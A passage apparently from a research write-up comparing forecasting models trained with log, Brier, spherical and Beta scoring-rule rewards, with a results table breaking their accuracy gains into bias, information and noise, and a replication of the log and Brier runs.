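| Reward | Brier | ECE | Observed gain | Bias | Information | Noise | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 11.2% | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
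| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 11.4% | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 9.7% | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 9.9% | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 7.0% | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

Lower bias was the largest part of the gain for every reward, though only barely for Beta(8,8). For Beta(2,8), it made up three quarters of the fitted gain. The Brier-trained model gained the most from information, but it gained even more from lower bias. The log-trained model reached almost the same score with less added information and a larger reduction in noise.

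The fitted totals fall short of the observed gains by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points, or between a tenth and a sixth of each gain. Some differences between rewards are smaller than this shortfall. For example, Beta(2,8) beats the Brier reward on bias by 0.9 points, which is weak evidence that it does better on bias. The Brier and log rewards differ by 2.4 points on information, which is more than the shortfall.

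The main comparison used only one model per reward, so Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each. The Brier-trained models again had more information than the log-trained models, but also more noise and bias. The log-trained models now had the slightly better average Brier score (0.165 against 0.166), and average AUROC was 0.740 for both. AUROC can be the same despite the difference in information because, for a given base rate, it depends in this statistical model only on γ²/(γ + δ), so extra noise can cancel extra information.
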